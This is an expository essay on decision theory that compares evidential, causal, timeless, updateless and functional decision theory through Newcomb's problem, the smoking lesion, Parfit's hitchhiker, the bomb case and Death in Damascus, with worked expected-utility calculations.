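Many people find EDT's advice attractive in these two cases. It looks much worse in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Schwarz works through a version with a gene instead of a lesion. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. The agent thinks that smokers have an 80% chance of cancer and non-smokers a 20% chance. EDT gives

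Smoking: 0.8·(−9) + 0.2·1 = −7

Not smoking: 0.2·(−10) + 0.8·0 = −2

so the agent should give up smoking, although this does nothing to prevent cancer. CDT uses the same probability of cancer for both options, so smoking comes out ahead by 1.

Altair derives a general condition from a similar case. EDT recommends a harmless pleasure only if its value, divided by the disutility of the disease, is greater than the difference in risk between those who indulge and those who don't. Here the pleasure's value is a tenth of the disutility of cancer, but the difference in risk is 60 percentage points, so EDT advises against it. The objection is that this difference should not matter, because the agent cannot affect the risk.

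Defenders of EDT reply that the agent usually has better evidence than the act of smoking. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice the desire before deciding. Once they know about it, smoking says nothing more about the gene:

P(cancer | desire and smoking) = P(cancer | desire)

Philosophers say the desire "screens off" the correlation, and call this the tickle defence, after the feeling that reveals the gene. Suppose an agent with the desire has an 80% chance of cancer whether or not they smoke. EDT then scores smoking at −7 and not smoking at −8, so it recommends smoking.

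Ellery Eells, who developed the defence in the early 1980s, thought it also led EDT to recommend two-boxing. If the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, and the agent knows what they are, the choice gives the agent no further evidence about what is in the box. An evidential theorist who wants to recommend both smoking and one-boxing therefore has to find a relevant difference between the two cases. One possibility is that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does, while the gene affects only a desire that the agent can feel.

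But a gene could influence choices in ways the agent doesn't notice. Lewis and John Pollock objected that a decision theory should also apply to people who don't know their own beliefs and desires. For such people, the correlation may remain, in which case EDT will still recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. The tickle defence therefore makes such recommendations rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) defends EDT against the majority view that rational agents should choose by what their actions are likely to cause.

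### Would a different evaluation rule help?

We can test whether Newcomb's problem calls for a new way to evaluate gambles by replacing expected utility with Buchak's REU. If utility equals money and r(p) = p², REU weights the possible gain of $1,000,000 by the square of its probability.

| | Evidential probabilities | Causal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.99²·1,000,000 = 980,100 | 1,000,000q² |
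| Two-box | 1,000 + 0.01²·1,000,000 = 1,100 | 1,000,000q² + 1,000 |

Applying a risk function changes the scores but not the recommendations. With causal probabilities, two-boxing scores exactly $1,000 higher under every risk function, because it raises the worst outcome by $1,000 and doesn't change the chance of getting the further million.

With evidential probabilities, a sufficiently cautious agent would switch to two-boxing, since one-boxing is better only if r(0.99) − r(0.01) is greater than 0.001. An agent who follows maximin, which considers only the worst outcome of each option, takes both boxes because this guarantees at least $1,000. But with risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, the agent switches only when k reaches about 690, and the table uses k = 2. For less extreme attitudes to risk, the supposition rule determines the choice.

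The disagreement between EDT and CDT also doesn't involve the independence axiom. Suppose one lottery ticket gives a 99% chance of $1,000,000 and otherwise nothing, and another gives a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and otherwise $1,000. An evidential agent and a causal agent who maximize expected utility and value money in the same way will both prefer the first ticket. They choose differently in Newcomb's problem because only the evidential agent thinks that one-boxing amounts to taking the first ticket and two-boxing to taking the second.

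### Joyce's common form

The two theories can share a single formula, in which P_A is again the probability on the supposition that the agent does A, and w is a complete way the world might be:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(w)·u(w)

Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* calls theories of this kind "suppositional". EDT supposes an act A by conditioning on it, as if the agent had learned it. Many versions of CDT suppose A by "imaging". In the simplest kind of imaging, the probability of each world where the agent doesn't do A moves to the most similar world where the agent does. According to John Collins's *Supposition and Choice*, the whole dispute is about which of these ways of revising beliefs is appropriate.

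In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) set out to show that EDT and CDT rest on the same principles, which writing them in the same notation doesn't establish. EDT already had a theorem that derived its formula from conditions on preferences, but earlier theorems for CDT assumed that agents could have preferences about very strange options. One required an act good or bad enough to offset any difference in circumstances, so that someone could be indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life and a thousand years of peace.

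Joyce starts with two rankings, one of how likely things are under different suppositions and one of how desirable they are. The first might compare how likely rain is if I take an umbrella with how likely it is if I don't. A rational agent's beliefs and desires must follow the same laws under a supposition as without one, and supposing something must not change how much the agent values a fully described outcome. Given these conditions and some more technical ones, exactly one set of probabilities P_A fits the rankings, along with a utility function u that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The agent then ranks actions by the formula above.

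EDT requires P_A to be a conditional probability, while CDT requires it to reflect the agent's beliefs about causes. Joyce concludes that the theories share an account of value and disagree only about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

The theorem also helps EDT. Conditional probability is usually defined by dividing by the probability of the action, so it is undefined for an action the agent is certain not to take. Someone certain to two-box could not say that one-boxing would be better news. Joyce's framework allows the probability under a supposition to be defined in such cases too.

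However, the laws Joyce imposes under each supposition already lead to averaging utilities, and someone who accepts Buchak's theory would reject those laws. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a rational agent must average utilities. It does show that people who agree on expected utility can still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

### When free information hurts

Brian Skyrms noticed that an evidential agent might pay not to see inside the opaque box. Suppose someone will reveal the contents unless the agent pays $100,000. Once the agent has seen inside, the choice carries no evidence about the contents, so the agent will take both boxes. If, before looking, the agent thinks they are equally likely to one-box or two-box, the opaque box has a 50% chance of being full. Looking therefore yields $1,001,000 or $1,000 with equal probability, which averages $501,000. Paying and then one-boxing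 has an expected value of $890,000, so EDT recommends paying. If the agent also takes their willingness to look as evidence that the predictor expected them to two-box, looking seems even worse.

Information can do harm if gathering it changes the world. *The Value of Knowledge* cites an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello uses up a match by lighting it to check that it is dry. But looking into the box changes nothing, so a causal agent has no reason to avoid it. That agent expects $501,000 from two-boxing whether or not it looks first.

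In *Only CDT values knowledge* (2024), Michael Nielsen asked which expected-utility maximizers are always safe from this problem. He let both their supposition rule and their learning rule (how they revise beliefs after an observation) vary. Under his assumptions, free information never hurts if and only if the agent supposes actions by the simple kind of imaging and learns by conditioning.

Imaging works because it assigns each world w a single counterpart w_A, the most similar world in which the agent does A. The value of A is then

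EU(A) = Σ P(w)·u(w_A)

Conditioning on a finding may raise or lower the expected value of A, but because the probabilities P(w) are the same for every action, the average over all possible findings equals the value beforehand. I. J. Good's proof that free information can't hurt relies on this equality, which EDT violates. For the agent who is equally likely to make either choice, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 if the box is full and nothing if it is empty. The average is $500,000, but EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 before the agent looks.

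Nielsen's result is a good argument for CDT if a rational agent should never pay to avoid free information. An evidential theorist can deny that principle, since agents who refuse to look and then one-box usually get the million, while those who look usually find an empty box. The principle therefore gives a one-boxer little independent reason to switch to CDT.

An agent that adopts CDT may also still refuse information if it evaluates gambles by a rule other than expected utility. The REU agent choosing between Allais's gambles cannot influence which ticket wins, so causal and evidential probabilities are the same, yet it still refuses to learn the ticket's colour.

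## How do functional and updateless decision theory answer these problems?

CDT recommends smoking in the lesion problem and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. EDT recommends taking one box, but it can also advise against smoking. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot both take one box and smoke, because in each problem something the agent can't affect has already determined whether it gets the large prize.

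The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the two problems differ. Suppose a causal agent is offered two binding commitments: to take only one box, starting before the prediction, and to refrain from smoking, starting before any cancer develops. The agent will accept the first but refuse the second, because only the first improves its chance of the large prize. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this is because the predictor models how the agent decides, while the lesion does not. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory try to build this difference into the way an agent evaluates its options.

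### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky outlined timeless decision theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) and set it out at length in a 2010 paper. Its central rule is that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation.

Altair explains the idea with two calculating machines. Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers, who have never had any contact, each build a machine and use it to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. If we learn that the third digit of the Chinese result is odd, we should be almost certain that the third digit of the Mayan result is odd too. But an ordinary causal diagram has no arrow between the machines. Adding a common cause doesn't help, because once we know that both machines multiply correctly, we learn nothing more about the digit from their shared history. Yudkowsky instead adds a node for the product itself, with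 arrows to both machines.

A timeless agent treats its own decision in the same way. It adds a node for the output of its decision computation, with arrows to its act and to everything else that depends on the same computation, such as a copy's act or a good prediction. It then sets this node to each possible output in turn, works out what would follow, and picks the best output. Anything that doesn't depend on the computation, such as a lesion, stays fixed. The agent does this after updating its probabilities on what it has observed.

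### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai dropped that last step in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes a decision algorithm for an AI. The algorithm, S, receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. It has a list of programs, each representing a way the world might be, and a utility function over how those programs run. For each possible Y, it estimates how they would run if S returned Y whenever it received X. It then chooses the Y that maximizes

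Σ P_Y(E)·U(E)

where E is a combined history of all the programs and P_Y(E) is its probability on the supposition that the output is Y. The algorithm never rules out the worlds in which it would have received a different input. It can ignore them only if its output makes no difference to them.

An updateless agent can still behave as if it learned from experience. Suppose an urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn without replacement. The agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. After one red draw, it should answer 4/9, because that answer gives the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. An agent that updated on the first draw would give the same answer.

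The 2009 version chooses an output for one input at a time, which makes it hard for copies with different inputs to coordinate. A later version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out formally, chooses a whole policy f that assigns an output to every input:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)·U(E)

M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements policy f. The agent finds the best policy before considering any input, then looks up the action that policy assigns to the input it receives. According to the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the theory treats consequences more like EDT than CDT.

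### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed these ideas into functional decision theory (FDT), whose central notion is subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it, so if its output were different, both would behave differently. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down a calculator's answer, what the scribe writes depends on the answer both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental correlation is not subjunctive dependence. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

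We can write the causal and functional rules side by side:

CDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is expected utility, P is the agent's probabilities and G is a diagram of what depends on what. The "do" operation sets one variable to a value and changes only what depends on that variable. CDT applies this operation to the agent's physical act, and FDT applies it to the output of the agent's decision function.

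The causal agent uses the observation x to rule out possibilities, while the functional agent uses it to identify which output it is choosing, namely what the function returns when it receives x. The functional agent can therefore give weight to possibilities in which it would never have observed x.

| Theory | What the agent varies | What changes as a result | Standpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Its act | Effects of the act | After observing |
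| Evidential | The news that it acts | Everything correlated with the act | After observing |
| Timeless | The output of its computation | Everything that depends on that computation | After observing |
| Updateless (later version) | Its whole policy | Everything that depends on the policy | Before observing |
| Functional | The function's output for the present observation | Everything that depends on that output, including what the agent observes | Before observing, in effect |

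Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent also chooses a whole policy. They use the simpler formula because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider two identical, deterministic agents who must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

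A causal agent assigns some probability p to the copy's cooperating and holds it fixed:

Cooperate: 2p

Defect: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

The causal agent defects whatever p is, and so does its copy, so each gets 1. An evidential agent treats its own cooperation as certain evidence that the copy cooperates, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. A functional agent makes the same comparison, but because one function produces both acts, so supposing a different output changes both.

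The copy doesn't have to be perfect. If the other player's choice depends on the same function and matches the agent's 90% of the time, cooperating has an expected value of 0.9·2 = 1.8 and defecting has an expected value of 0.9·1 + 0.1·3 = 1.2. Cooperating is better whenever the probability of a match is above 75%. But the theory doesn't recommend cooperating with everyone. Altair points out that a timeless agent will defect if it knows its partner will cooperate regardless.

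EDT and FDT disagree when the correlation doesn't involve the agent's decision function. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: the house is free of termites and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. Causal and functional agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever the house is free of termites, and so loses an extra $1,000·(1 − t) on average, where t is the chance of termites. The tickle defence doesn't help the evidential agent, which pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

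### Parfit's hitchhiker

CDT and EDT both do badly in this problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will pay. Death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once safely in the city, the agent must decide whether to pay.

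A causal agent refuses to pay because paying costs $1,000 and can't affect the rescue, which has already happened. An evidential agent also refuses, because it already knows that the driver rescued it, so its choice is no longer evidence about that. If these agents can foresee that they will refuse, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost always leave them behind.

A functional agent instead considers each output its function could have on reaching the city. If the output is "pay", there is a 99% chance that the driver believes the promise:

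Pay: 0.99·(−1,000) + 0.01·(−1,000,000) = −10,990

If the output is "refuse", the driver is fooled only 1% of the time:

Refuse: 0.01·0 + 0.99·(−1,000,000) = −990,000

So the agent pays, and it would pay any driver who is right more than about 50.03% of the time. Strangely, the agent is already in the city when it makes this calculation, yet it gives a 99% weight to dying in the desert if it refuses.

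Paying the driver has the same structure as one-boxing in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this difference comes from how the stories are told, though they also note that the driver's story has moral overtones. Those overtones are enough to explain the difference, because someone who cares about repaying the person who saved their life has a reason to pay under any of the three theories. The case therefore tests the theories only if the hitchhiker is purely selfish.

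### Expected utility, with a different supposition

Yudkowsky and Soares state plainly that "All three of EDT, CDT, and FDT are expected utility theories". The difference lies in the supposition rule.

FDT therefore keeps the independence axiom. In the hitchhiker's problem, one lottery gives a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of death, and another gives a 1% chance of losing nothing and a 99% chance of death. A causal agent and a functional agent with the same utilities both prefer the first lottery, but they disagree about whether paying amounts to choosing it. We can also change the evaluation rule without changing the supposition. If utility equals money, a functional agent that uses Buchak's risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p² values paying at −20,880 and refusing at −999,900, so it also pays.

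*Towards a New Decision Theory* is more tentative about expected utility, calling it "a temporary placeholder" when discussing mathematical uncertainty. An agent with limited computing power doesn't know everything that follows from its output, and Wei Dai left open whether averaging utilities is the right response to that kind of ignorance. Dai questioned how far the formula extends but didn't propose a replacement for independence in the post.

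It is less clear whether FDT can justify its averaging. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's representation theorem also applies to FDT. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts this for two reasons. The theorem requires probabilities to stay coherent under each supposition, which is hard to guarantee when the supposition is mathematically false. It also requires that, on the supposition of an act, the agent performs that act. But when a functional agent considers refusing a blackmailer, it mostly imagines never receiving the threat, and so never refusing. FDT can keep the formula without the theorem, but then it needs another argument for the formula.

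### Supposing something mathematically impossible

A function that returns "one box" for a certain input does so by mathematical necessity. To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent has to suppose that the function returns something else, which is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

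Schwarz explains why the problem is serious. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the function returned "two boxes", the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million. The agent must therefore hold some mathematical facts fixed and give up others, and FDT has no rule for choosing which. If supposing a different output for this problem may also change the function's output for another problem, the agent might choose an act here because of its advantages there.

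William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, the nearest world where a mathematical truth fails might have no atoms, and so nothing of value. A functional agent should not be imagining such a world when it thinks about two-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. This reply works only while the agent is unsure of its own output, because a mathematician exploring an open conjecture doesn't know it is false. Their better reply is that CDT has a similar difficulty. Given the past and the laws of nature, a deterministic agent can take only one action, so a causal agent also has to imagine something that can't happen. However, supposing a different physical act doesn't contradict mathematics, and philosophers have worked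 out detailed accounts of how to do it.

Schwarz suggests avoiding the problem by supposing something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here". Some possible agents do take one box, so the supposition contradicts no theorem. This would preserve much of FDT's advice, but the theory would then be about the agent's dispositions instead of an abstract function.

### When do two processes run the same function?

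Even with an account of such suppositions, the agent would need to know what depends on its function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same in both places, but the same function if it means the opposite there. MacAskill concludes that nothing about the machines themselves determines whether they compute the same function, and therefore that nothing determines whether a predictor is running the agent's function.

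The example is less damaging than it looks. If addition had a different result, and our calculator had shown a different sum for that reason, the foreign one would have too, under either reading of the sign. The agent needs to know whether the prediction would have changed along with its choice, and two processes can be linked in this way without being identical. But this reply still depends on the missing account of what would have changed. Altair also admits that deciding where to put the logical nodes "is not yet an algorithmic process".

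MacAskill also points out that most predictors don't simulate anyone. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where someone comes from. FDT would then apparently recommend two-boxing, although much of its appeal was that it recommended one-boxing. A defender can accept this because the case is more like the smoking lesion than like Newcomb's original predictor. An English person couldn't change their nationality by committing to one-box before the prediction, so an agent following causal decision theory would have no reason to make that commitment.

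MacAskill also considers a series of mechanisms that begins with a simple physical process and gradually becomes more like a predictor. He finds it implausible that a tiny physical change somewhere in the series should switch the right choice from two boxes to one. But the prediction can depend on the agent's output to different degrees. If d is the probability that the prediction would follow a change in that output, one-boxing adds $1,000,000·d to the expected prize and costs $1,000. FDT's advice therefore switches at d = 0.1%, where the two options are equally good, which is no stranger than a switch in any other close decision. FDT still lacks a method for calculating d.

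### The bomb

A more direct criticism is that FDT requires people to do things they know will turn out badly. In MacAskill's example, someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the person's choice and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The person learns from a note that the predictor expected them to take the right box. They are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

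CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb, because if the person's function returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb in the box. MacAskill objects that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle under which an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

Evaluated before the prediction, the functional agent's policy looks good. Always taking the left box saves $100 and carries a 1 in 10²⁴ risk of burning to death. It is the better policy unless burning is worse than losing $10²⁶, and people accept far larger risks of death to save much less. The policy looks terrible only to someone who already knows that the predictor has erred.

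Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying Parfit's driver, since a selfish agent in the city knows that refusing leaves it $1,000 richer. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay must reject or restrict the principle. Even without the principle, though, taking the left box in the bomb case is hard to accept. The agent there made no promise or earlier plan, and nobody else will ever benefit from its choice. The only reason to take the left box is that the policy would have done well in cases the agent knows it isn't in.

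*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping the recommendations but explaining them as cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. This makes paying the driver easier to understand, because the earlier self in the desert wanted the later one to pay. The explanation is less convincing in the bomb case, where the earlier self may never have thought about that choice.

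In a milder example from Schwarz, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never face blackmail again. FDT can recommend refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because the threat has already arrived. Some defenders reply that the person may be only a hypothetical version of themselves, whom the blackmailer is imagining to predict what the real one would do. Schwarz answers that a real person can be sure of being real. FDT's advice also depends on how accurate the predictor is. In a version where paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000, an agent following FDT refuses only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a thousand of those who would refuse.

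### Is winning a fair test?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that agents who follow it end up with more utility. They limit this claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, but they have no formal definition of fairness.

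Whether one-boxers or two-boxers end up richer depends on whom we compare. Among people who can already see $1 million in a transparent box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more, but among everyone who enters the room, those who would take one box do far better. Schwarz considers the first comparison a better test of a choice but admits that this can't be proved. MacAskill adds that which theory does best depends on whether it is meant to evaluate acts, dispositions or decision procedures.

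In another of Schwarz's examples, even the second comparison is inconclusive. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having one. A man who had the same father but followed CDT would stay childless and be happier. Families of FDT agents last longer than families of CDT agents but are miserable, so it is hard to say which group has won.

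Groups can create a similar problem. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai imagines a population of mostly timeless or updateless agents and a few causal ones, who meet at random in prisoner's dilemmas and can't tell each other apart. With the payoffs used above and one causal agent in ten, the updateless agents cooperate and average 0.9·2 = 1.8, while the causal agents defect and average 0.9·3 + 0.1·1 = 2.8. The updateless agents are still right to cooperate by their own standard, since they would get 1 if they all defected. But a causal agent has no reason to become updateless. One commenter replied that it always helps if others wrongly think your choice is tied to theirs, just as it helps to be able to cheat unnoticed. That explains the result, but it also shows that the more successful agents need not have the better theory.

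Causal agents might also match the success of functional agents without using FDT. Schwarz points out that a causal agent will refuse blackmail if it is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, and will cooperate with its copy if it cares about the copy. Such an agent would still two-box, but Schwarz thinks Newcomb's problem hardly ever arises in real life.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, rejects the test because what counts as doing better under uncertainty is the question a decision theory has to answer. DiGiovanni also criticizes theorists who begin with a verdict, such as "I should cooperate with my copy", and then look for a rule that delivers it. A verdict is a claim that there are good reasons for an act, so it can't be one of those reasons. One possible reason to cooperate with a copy is that the two choices are guaranteed to match. To DiGiovanni,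 this sounds like choosing an act because it would be good news, which is what people dislike about EDT. Defenders of FDT reply that the agent is its algorithm and so really controls both choices. DiGiovanni thinks we should accept this only if we have independent grounds for identifying ourselves with algorithms.

One could defend strong intuitions by saying that they may reflect good reasons we haven't yet put into words. DiGiovanni replies that we rarely find out whether such intuitions were right, so we have little evidence that they are reliable. By the same standard, horror at the thought of taking the bomb doesn't refute FDT. But the principle behind MacAskill's example, that one shouldn't choose what one knows to be worse, is plausible on its own, so this criticism doesn't defeat it. DiGiovanni also suggests that the approach would undermine most money-pump arguments, since they show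 that a pattern of choices is bad without showing what is wrong with the preferences behind any single choice.

### Wei Dai's list of puzzles

By 2023, Wei Dai was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track. He thought it had mainly shown how much harder decision theory is than people had realized. The 2023 post lists several problems besides the mixed population.

Some objections concern what the agent values. The theory's utility function covers whole histories of the world, so it cannot represent caring more about oneself than about an identical copy, although people seem to care in this way. The theory also treats disputes about what to infer from one's own existence as differences of preference, without explaining where those preferences come from.

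Other problems arise between agents. If each does better by committing first, both have a reason to commit as early as possible, even before they have thought things through. This problem is even harder for agents that try to ignore what they have learned by reasoning as well as what they have observed, and nobody has a clear method for ignoring both. The theory also assumes that an agent can read its own source code and so treat its links to other agents as mathematical problems. Humans can't do this, so it is unclear how they should follow the theory.

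A commenter working on a mathematical approach called infra-Bayesianism was more hopeful, arguing that progress on learning agents supports the theory's main intuitions, but doubted that any theory could be best in every game. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A rock never swerves, so any sensible agent swerves to avoid it and the rock wins every time, while two copies of the sensible agent can at best take turns winning or toss a coin to decide who wins. Wei Dai found the approach interesting but still considered most of the problems wide open.

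## What if deciding changes what the best decision is?

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent can make up its mind and stick to it, because taking both boxes looks $1,000 better no matter how certain the agent is that it will take both. In other problems, an option looks worse as the agent becomes more certain of choosing it.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper described the best-known case in 1978. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, adds dollar amounts to it. A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who says that he is coming for the traveller tomorrow. The traveller can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and will die only if Death is in the same city. Survival is worth $1,000. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting where the traveller would go, and he is always right.

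The traveller can't change where Death will be, so CDT holds fixed the probability d that he will be in Damascus:

Stay: 1,000·(1 − d)

Flee: 1,000·d − 1

But because Death predicts perfectly, d must equal the traveller's own probability of staying.

| Probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 999 |
| 90% | 100 | 899 |
| 50.05% | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| 10% | 900 | 99 |
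| 0% | 1,000 | −1 |

Under CDT, a traveller who is sure of either staying in Damascus or fleeing to Aleppo should do the other. Under EDT, the traveller should stay whatever they expect to do, because fleeing means dying in Aleppo instead of Damascus, and a dollar poorer.

### The psychopath button

In a case Andy Egan published in 2007, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

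Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, gives pressing a utility of 10 if the man is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing a utility of 0. The man begins with a 1% probability of being a psychopath, which would rise to 90% if he learned that he was going to press. CDT scores pressing at

Before he decides: 0.01·(−100) + 0.99·10 = 8.9

Once he is sure he will press: 0.9·(−100) + 0.1·10 = −89

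If he decides not to press, he becomes certain that he is not a psychopath, and pressing looks worth 10 again. Egan objects that CDT, applied to the man's initial beliefs, recommends an act that will very probably kill him.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, replies that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, neither does the button. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also defends CDT by appealing to what causal theorists already accept about Newcomb's problem, that an act's being bad news is no reason to avoid it. But the cases differ, because a two-boxer who is sure of taking both boxes still thinks this is the better choice, while the man at the button disapproves of pressing, by CDT's own standard, as soon as he has decided to do it.

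### Options that survive being chosen

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, turned this difference into a test. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent supposes it has settled on that option. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept, because the agent has no reason to move away from a ratifiable option. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. An agent who has settled on one box thinks the million is almost certainly there, but can still get another $1,000 by taking both. Jeffrey used the test to argue that an evidential agent should two-box.

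In Death in Damascus and at the button, however, neither option is ratifiable, so the test alone gives no advice. Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce therefore model deliberation as a gradual process. Suppose the traveller starts out 90% sure of staying. Fleeing looks better, by 899 to 100, but the traveller should not leave yet, because seeing this makes them more likely to flee, and so makes it more likely that Death is in Aleppo. The traveller raises the probability of fleeing a little, recalculates both values and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing, at a 50.05% chance of staying.

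This is compatible with CDT. Joyce (2009) explains that a causal agent ignores what its acts reveal, except where this bears on what those acts are likely to cause. The traveller's growing confidence about fleeing does bear on that, because it is evidence of where Death is.

The man at the button also reaches a resting point. If q is his probability of pressing, his probability of being a psychopath is 0.9q, and pressing is worth

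−100·0.9q + 10·(1 − 0.9q) = 10 − 99q

This is zero when q is about 10%. Arntzenius points out that such a resting point always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and small changes in the agent's probabilities cause only small changes in how it revises them. This follows from Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a suitable space to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. If there are several resting points, Arntzenius thinks an ideally rational agent will be at the one with the highest utility.

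It is less clear what the agent should then do. Joyce permits the traveller to stay or to flee. Arntzenius thinks the theory specifies only how confident a rational agent will be of performing each act, which he admits is odd for a decision theory. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's approach often calculates expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

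Schwarz questions whether an agent should always deliberate until its inclinations settle. Suppose Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but his sister kills anyone who ends up unsure what they will do. A traveller who simply picks a city has a 40% chance of surviving, while one who deliberates to the resting point ends up unsure and is certain to die. Yet neither city is ratifiable, because whichever one the traveller picks, the other then looks safer.

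### When the settled answer looks wrong

Even without the sister, the resting point can be bad. Under Joyce's view, the traveller may pay $1 to flee while knowing that Death will be waiting in Aleppo. In 2014, Arif Ahmed made the problem worse with a version in which both cities are free to reach and someone offers to sell the traveller a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether the traveller will buy the coin but not how it will land. Buying it gives the traveller a 50% chance of survival, and refusing it means certain death.

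CDT still advises against buying the coin. Whatever probability the traveller assigns to Death being in Damascus, going to at least one of the cities has a value of 500 or more, while buying the coin has a value of 500 minus its price.

Levinstein and Soares devised another case that doesn't depend on how a causal agent deliberates. The traveller can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

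| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Staying in Damascus or going to Aleppo is better than climbing Olympus when Death is in the other city or on the mountain. A traveller who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city values each city at 500 and the climb at −1. A traveller who follows CDT therefore chooses one of the cities and gets 0, although climbing would have brought 500.

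FDT avoids all these results because it treats Death's location as depending on the output of the traveller's decision function. In the original problem, staying is worth 0 and fleeing −1, so the traveller stays. With Ahmed's coin, either city is worth 0 and the coin 499, so the traveller buys the coin. With the third option, the traveller climbs Olympus. EDT gives the same advice, but Levinstein and Soares think it does so for the wrong reason, since it would respond the same way to a correlation unrelated to the traveller's reasoning.

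A committed causal theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the climber who meets Death on Olympus would have gained another 500 by being anywhere else. Levinstein and Soares consider the right choice much more obvious here than in Newcomb's problem and use it as evidence for their theory. DiGiovanni's objection to starting from verdicts also applies to this argument. But Ahmed's coin example gives some reason to doubt causal theory even without FDT, because the causal traveller knows in advance that saving a dollar will mean certain death.

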